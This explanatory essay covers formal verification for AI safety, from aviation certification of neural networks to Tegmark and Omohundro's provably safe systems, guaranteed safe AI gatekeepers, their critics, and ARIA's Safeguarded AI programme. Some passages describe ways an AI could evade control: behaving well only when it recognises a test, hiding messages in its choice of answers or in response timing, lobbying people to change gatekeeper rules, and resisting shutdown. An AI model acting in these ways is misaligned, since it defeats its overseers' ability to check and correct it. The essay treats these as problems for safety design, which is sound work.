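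Neural networks don't fit this scheme well. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Testers of ordinary software also measure how much of the code their tests run, but a single input exercises every neuron in a network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the data, the training process, and how well the network performs on new and disturbed inputs.

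In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace reported on whether formal methods could supply some of that evidence. They tested the methods on a network that estimates how long a mechanical bearing will last, which ground crews use to plan maintenance. They concluded that formal methods can help to assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to scale better. Another EASA project, begun in 2022, chose ACAS Xu as one of its three test cases. The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use formal methods to assess a network's robustness. Robustness is a property of the network alone, so proving it does not rule out the kind of failure that Bak and Tran found.

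The binding rules are not yet final. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

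The industry's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is also late. A 2025 presentation of the draft, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the planned publication date, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change after training. It will also go no higher than level C, on a scale that rises to level A for software whose failure could be catastrophic. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will also refuse networks at levels A and B at first. A network with sole responsibility for avoiding collisions would probably be excluded, whatever its developers had proved about it.

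The US Federal Aviation Administration decides case by case what evidence to accept for a neural network. It has agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence for a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot, who makes the decision. The evidence covers the network's design and intended use, its training data and its test results.

None of this makes a proof compulsory. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, a 2026 paper, notes that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods developers should use to meet EASA's objectives. Bezzecchi and colleagues list formal methods and runtime monitors among the options under study.

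### The proof in an assurance case

Developers of safety-critical systems often present their evidence as an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts from a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. For the braking car on a test track, it might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| If all the claims below hold, the car never hits an obstacle | Machine-checked proof |
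| The car brakes at 5 metres per second squared or more | Brake tests, tyre inspections, a ban on driving in the wet |
| Speed and distance readings are accurate to within a stated error | Sensor tests in all permitted weather |
| The monitor runs every tenth of a second and controls the brakes | Timing tests, inspection of the wiring |
| The installed monitor is the one in the proof | Comparison of digital fingerprints, a verified compiler |
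| Obstacles on the track don't move | Fences, rules for staff |

The proof replaces a claim about every combination of speed, distance and network output with a few claims that people can test separately. It also shows which claims matter. Engineers can't complete the proof without a value for b, so they know they have to measure the brakes.

The proof doesn't strengthen the other evidence. If the car brakes as assumed on 999 trips out of 1,000, the theorem covers those 999, and something else has to keep the car safe on the remaining one. NASA (2024) has collected the kinds of evidence it considers relevant and necessary for learned components in aircraft, but people still have to judge how much is enough.

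Reviewers must also check whether the main claim is broad enough. For example, a car that brakes hard whenever its monitor blocks acceleration may never hit an obstacle, but a lorry could still hit it from behind.

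## Proposals to guarantee the safety of general AI by proof

The assurance case for the braking car works because people chose the test track, fenced it off and measured the brakes. General AI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, has no such limited, measured setting, because its users might ask it to design a drug, run a power grid or write to a million people. Two proposals, from 2023 and 2024, would still make proof a main safeguard for such systems.

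### Proof-carrying code

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a stated specification. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which the supplier of a program attaches the proof and the computer checks it before running the program. They would build this check into the hardware, so that a graphics processor would not run any program without a valid proof. They would also put tamper-resistant hardware in drones, robots and laboratory machines, which could then act only after checking that the action obeys a formal rule. Further rules would govern how people change the rules, for example by a vote.

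One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus, hires a laboratory to make the DNA and releases the virus from drones. Under the proposal, every stage would need a proof. The design program would not produce a virus without a proof that the virus was safe for humans, and the processors would not run an uncertified design program. Without the required proofs, the DNA synthesiser would not start and the drones would not take off. Any one of these checks could stop the attack.

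Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the verified programs to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. They argue that a network's advantage is in learning an algorithm, not in running it. Once a network has learned a useful algorithm, AI tools could rewrite it as ordinary code and prove the code correct. They admit that an AI able to write out its own knowledge as code might have to be as capable as the systems people want to control, so they also suggest that a second AI could extract the algorithm from the first one's weights. Nobody has yet done this for a large language model.

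Their paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The argument runs as follows:

1. By Gödel's completeness theorem, which is separate from his incompleteness theorems, any statement that is true in every structure satisfying some axioms has a proof from those axioms.
2. Computers have finitely many states. So if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be a way to violate it.
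3. A powerful enough AI may find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
4. People therefore need technology for which a safety proof exists.

Step 2 is right about a finite machine in a fully described environment, because a search through every state would either find a violation or amount to a proof. It is much weaker for a machine in the physical world, because a statement with no proof fails in some structure that satisfies the axioms, but that structure may not be the real world. For example, Euclid's postulates don't prove that the circles in Proposition I.1 meet, because the postulates also hold in the rational plane, where the circles don't meet. This doesn't enable anyone to draw two such circles on paper that fail to cross. Similarly, a safety proof may be impossible only because the environment model omits a helpful fact, such as a limit on how fast other aircraft can fly.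 Attackers also sometimes defeat a system that was proved safe, by using something that the model left out.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. That is true if the proof checker is correct, but in 2026 AI systems found several ways to make Lean's kernel accept a false statement as proved.

### Three components and their levels

The second proposal is more flexible. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 that includes Tegmark, Omohundro and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, define "guaranteed safe AI" by three components. An environment model, which they call a world model, describes how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee, relative to the model, that the system meets the specification. The specification should reflect levels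 of risk society has chosen, and the model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification.

Proponents of these proposals think testing alone can't provide enough assurance, because test results are reliable only if the system later meets situations like the ones in the tests. A deceptive system could recognise a test and behave well only then. A widely used AI also changes the world around it, so its tests go out of date.

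Each component can be more or less rigorous. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Level | Environment model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models from scientists | Rules in plain language, interpreted by an AI | A standard set of tests |
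| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal rules in which neural networks define some concepts | Fuzzing based on inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds | Formal rules that AI wrote in parts and people audited | Fuzzing that also uses the system's internal states |
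| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A search that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything that people want, in every context | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | The same, with a measure of how much is still uncovered |
| 9 | | | A sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

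Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels can differ within one system, which might have a strict model of the sensors and a looser one of the people nearby. Where people are hard to predict, the model can allow a set of behaviours. For example, a robot's designers might assume only that a person can walk in any direction at up to 3 metres per second, and then prove that the robot avoids the person in every case.

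A guarantee can also allow for the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step. The system then meets its specification in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9% if ε is one in a million, but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. The proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience with the model.

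### A gatekeeper for DNA

Both proposals can keep an AI from acting on the world directly by placing a gatekeeper in between, a checker that lets an action through only if a valid proof comes with it. Omohundro describes one for DNA synthesisers in a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a post by Nora Ammann, who helped write the 2024 paper. With some details filled in, it could work like this:

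1. A biosafety board lists the DNA sequences that it considers safe. The specification is that the machine makes only sequences on the list.
2. A researcher asks an AI for DNA that will make bacteria produce a certain enzyme. The AI can be a language model that nobody understands or trusts.
3. The AI returns a sequence with a proof that it meets the specification. Here the proof can be as simple as the sequence's position on the list.
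4. The gatekeeper compares the sequence with the entry at that position.
5. If they match, the synthesiser makes the sequence. Otherwise it does nothing.
6. If someone tampers with the gatekeeper, its hardware erases the cryptographic keys that it needs to operate the synthesiser.

Every sequence the machine makes has passed step 4, so it is on the list, whatever the AI intended. This conclusion assumes that the checker and the synthesiser work as modelled and that the gatekeeper is the only route to the controls. The board still has to judge which sequences are harmless. The conclusion doesn't cover what people do with the DNA afterwards, such as joining two permitted fragments into something dangerous.

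A gate for an agent's tool calls has to determine for itself whether a call obeys the rules. Because a gatekeeper requires the AI to supply a proof, it can enforce rules even when it could never work out alone whether an action obeys them. On a power grid, for instance, the AI might submit a schedule for the next hour with a proof that no line will overload at any level of demand within the forecast range.

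The proof only has to cover a short time ahead if a safe fallback exists. Ammann describes a design in which the gatekeeper checks only that a simpler backup controller could still take over safely after the next couple of steps. The braking monitor works this way, letting the network do anything that leaves the car able to stop.

A clever AI could also hide a message in its choice among valid answers. If 1,024 schedules would all pass, choosing one of them can convey ten bits of information, and over many hours those bits could spell out instructions to an accomplice. Ammann proposes also requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then convey at most one bit, by answering or declining to answer. Readers of the post replied that the time an AI takes to answer could carry information too, and one asked how much economically valuable work fits this restriction. Most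 useful tasks have many acceptable answers. Asking for the cheapest schedule might leave only one, but the AI would then have to prove that no cheaper schedule exists, which is usually much harder than proving a schedule is safe.

### Whether the model fits the world

The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith described the basic difficulty in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985). On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. Its radar had detected the rising moon, which the designers had not allowed for. Nobody launched a counter-attack, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the time.

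Smith argued that programmers always work from a model that leaves out most of the world. They write the specification in terms of the same model, so a proof of correctness shows only that the program agrees with the model. The program acts on the world itself, and the proof does not show how well the model fits the world. Suppose the software at Thule had come with a proof that it raised the alarm whenever strong echoes arrived from above the horizon. The moon produced such echoes, so the false alarm would have met the specification. Fetzer's later argument was about the gap between a program and the chip that runs it, whereas Smith's gap, between the model and the world, would remain even if the chip were perfect.

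In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson applies similar reasoning to the new proposals. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson thinks the threats that matter most are too complex to model and their starting conditions too hard to measure. Predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require a detailed simulation of a human body. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

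Ammann grants that every guarantee is about a model, but replies that the model doesn't have to be precise. It can overapproximate, which means allowing for everything that could really happen and some things that couldn't. For example, a model can correctly limit a temperature to below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Similarly, showing that a virus can't infect people doesn't require predicting how often a patient will cough. Ammann suggests checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to see whether any pair could let the virus in. This requires a model of a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius instead of a whole body, but the check would reject some useful gene therapies.

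This answers the point about measurement well, because a proof that covers every possible starting condition doesn't require anyone to know the actual one. It answers Smith less well, because somebody still has to establish that the model allows for everything. The people at Thule, for example, would have had to think of the moon. The virus check also covers only infection of human cells, so a virus that destroys wheat would pass.

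*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the software-testing researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, describes the difficulty as a series of gaps. People care about a property, write a specification to ensure it, build an implementation, and run it in reality, and an error can enter between any two of these. The boiler's stuck thermometer, for instance, is a gap between implementation and reality. Hatfield-Dodds argues that adding a formal model of the world only moves the problem, because the developers then have to convince everyone that the model is accurate. In Hatfield-Dodds's view, they would do better to spend the time listing the threats and asking directly why each one would or wouldn't happen.

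Dalrymple and colleagues answer that any approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that outsiders can challenge them. They also argue that an AI can only be a serious danger if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so accurate enough models of the world must be possible. The first reply is sound, though a written list of threats would make assumptions explicit too. The second doesn't go far enough, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while the defenders' model has to cover every plan.

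The two sides are closer on runtime monitors, which compare the model's predictions with what happens. Hatfield-Dodds calls them an excellent idea but thinks they would be pointless if developers really had a guarantee. If the guarantee is conditional, monitors are useful for checking whether the condition still holds. But "guaranteed safe" is then a misleading name, as one researcher who works on the approach admitted in the same discussion.

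The model's physics might also be wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubted that provably safe AI was feasible and pointed out that a proof might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current theories are extremely accurate within known limits, and that the specification can require the system to stay within those limits. Ammann restricts the claim further, to AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but can't yet discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone.

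### Whether anyone can specify the largest threats

Even with a good model, developers need a formal statement of what to prevent. Dickson does not expect anyone to prove that a chatbot never misinforms people, because a true statement can mislead in the wrong context and nobody knows in advance where a reply will end up. A loss of human control over AI would be even harder to define.

Ammann largely agrees about chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The approach suits areas that scientists understand well and that don't depend on what particular individuals do, such as electrical grids, supply chains and software. There, the specification can rule out certain states without describing everything that people value.

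Omohundro makes a similar retreat over DNA. The 2023 paper described design programs that would prove their designs safe for humans, and Hatfield-Dodds objected that this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replied that the proposal was never to determine automatically which sequences are safe, only to keep machines from making anything outside an approved list. That version is feasible because the board makes the biological judgement, and the proof has to cover little more than checking a list.

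Hatfield-Dodds complains that defenders of the approach talk about closed, well-understood areas when they argue that it is feasible, and about the dangers of general AI when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, because a verified power-grid controller doesn't make a general AI safe. Ammann's best answer is that narrow uses of the approach can limit the damage that a hostile AI or its users could do, particularly if AI makes it cheap to produce many of them. For example, verified software would give an intruder fewer ways in. This is a reasonable goal, but it is different from guaranteeing that an AI system is safe.

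The guarantee also depends on how widely people install the gatekeepers. Hatfield-Dodds notes that a "tool" AI, which only answers questions, becomes an agent once somebody repeatedly asks it what to do next and has a robot carry out the answers. Omohundro replies that the gatekeepers belong on the robots and laboratory machines, where they would work whatever kind of AI sent the commands. But each theorem covers only machines that have a gatekeeper, and an attacker would look for one that doesn't. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for a global hardware standard, but a proof cannot ensure that people adopt it.

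Dickson also expects AI to help too late. Dickson argues that AI is clearly useful for finding proofs, but that the hard parts are the models and specifications, and an AI able to produce those might already be dangerous. Ammann expects AI assistants to help experts write models and to point out surprising consequences, while people audit the results. Later events partly support both arguments. Anthropic's proofs about fuzzing harnesses show that AI can now produce proofs on a scale that once seemed impractical. But the harnesses already existed, so the proofs give little evidence about whether AI can help model a city or a human body.

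### Loosening the specification

Much of the difficulty comes from having to settle the specification before the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss several ways to make the specification less rigid, each of which changes what the guarantee means.

One proposal is to use several candidate specifications at once. If a system provably satisfies all of them, only one of the candidates needs to be right. But there may be no such system. Suppose one engineer wants a boiler's valve to open fully within a second of overheating, and another wants it to take at least five seconds, so that a rush of cold water doesn't crack the metal. No controller can do both. Engineers could instead give each candidate a probability of being right. If they assign 70%, 20% and 10% to three specifications and a controller satisfies the first two, they can claim a 90% chance that it meets the right one. That figure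 depends on their probabilities being accurate and on the right specification being among the three.

Bengio has proposed a method of this kind for the environment model. A neural network estimates how probable many theories are, given the data, and its estimates should approach the correct values as it gets more computing power. Ammann points out that this guarantee is weaker than a proved limit, because at any moment the calculation may have missed an important theory.

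Developers can also learn the specification from data, for example by inferring what people want from how they behave. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data don't determine what people want. A driver who never exceeds 100 kilometres an hour may want to obey the law or to save fuel. Both motives fit every ordinary trip, but they can lead to different choices on an empty road with no speed limit. A proof based on learned preferences shows that the system satisfies the preferences the learning program inferred. As with a learned classifier for harmful text, people need separate evidence that the inference is right.

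A third option is to keep revising the specification. AI systems can search for cases in which a system obeys the specification but does something people dislike, and people can then add a rule against it. If they only add requirements, the old theorem still holds and only the new requirements need proof. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. The guarantee covers only the current version of the rules. The power to revise the rules also needs protection, because an AI that can't get past a gatekeeper might persuade people to change what the gatekeeper checks.

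In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that giving a machine any fixed objective is a mistake, because designers will leave out something that matters. He argues that a capable machine will pursue the objective anyway and resist being switched off, since it can't achieve the objective while off. Russell proposes that machines instead try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal version of this idea, treats the interaction as a game in which a person and an AI share a goal but only the person knows what it is.

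An example shows why uncertainty helps. Suppose an AI could sell a family's house, and it estimates a 60% chance that the sale would benefit the family by 10 units and a 40% chance that it would harm them by 10.

- If it sells without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it does nothing, the value is 0.
- If it asks, and the family agrees only when the sale would benefit them, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

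The AI therefore does best by asking, and accepting a refusal if it gets one. If it were certain that the sale was a good idea, it would gain nothing by asking.

But the result depends on how the AI models the family. If they give the wrong answer with probability e, the value of asking is 6 − 10e. When e exceeds 0.4, this value is below 2, and the AI calculates that it does better by selling the house without asking. A proof that such a system benefits people therefore has to assume how their behaviour relates to what they want. Although the designers no longer fix the objective in advance, they still fix the rule by which the AI learns it, and an error in that rule can do the same damage as an error in the objective.

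Dalrymple and colleagues deal with part of Russell's concern by separating the safety specification from the system's goal. They require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, after which it gains nothing by doing more, whereas a system that maximises profit always has a reason to seek more.

### How ARIA's programme changed

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. Dalrymple began it in 2024. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

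In November 2025 the programme dropped its planned machine-learning track, which would have paid a team to develop AI systems for this kind of work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all exceeded expectations, so many of the abilities the track was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive soon without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

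ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason for the new direction in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026. International agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely to be reached in time, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. ARIA does not say that the critics' arguments prompted the change, and in 2025 it said its conviction in the original vision was unchanged. But the programme has moved towards the narrower uses that the critics considered more realistic.

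The programme now has two parts. The first is an open-source toolkit for large groups of AI agents to build formal models and proofs while people write and audit the specifications. This part includes work on a common language for systems that mix software, physical processes and uncertainty, and on how the people affected by a specification should help choose it. The second part applies such tools to real problems, starting with cybersecurity. Later possibilities include energy, transport and medical devices. ARIA is looking for applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

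Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. HACMS, an American military research programme, provides a precedent. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter. That software took a great deal of expert labour, which ARIA hopes AI can now replace.

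The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann lists several unresolved questions, including how quickly the methods can spread beyond cybersecurity and whether leading AI models will stay reasonably steerable until 2030. The second matters because AI will help to write the models and specifications as well as the proofs.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project from ARIA's 2026 call for work on cybersecurity. The project involves researchers at Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, and aims to build verified software for running language models on shared servers. Such software uses many shortcuts for speed, such as processing several people's requests together and reusing earlier calculations. The researchers hope to prove that the fast version still computes the results specified by the model's mathematical description. They are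 also concerned about failures that could expose one customer's queries to another. Success would give users good reason to believe that the server runs the model correctly and keeps their data separate, but a correctly run model can still give harmful advice.
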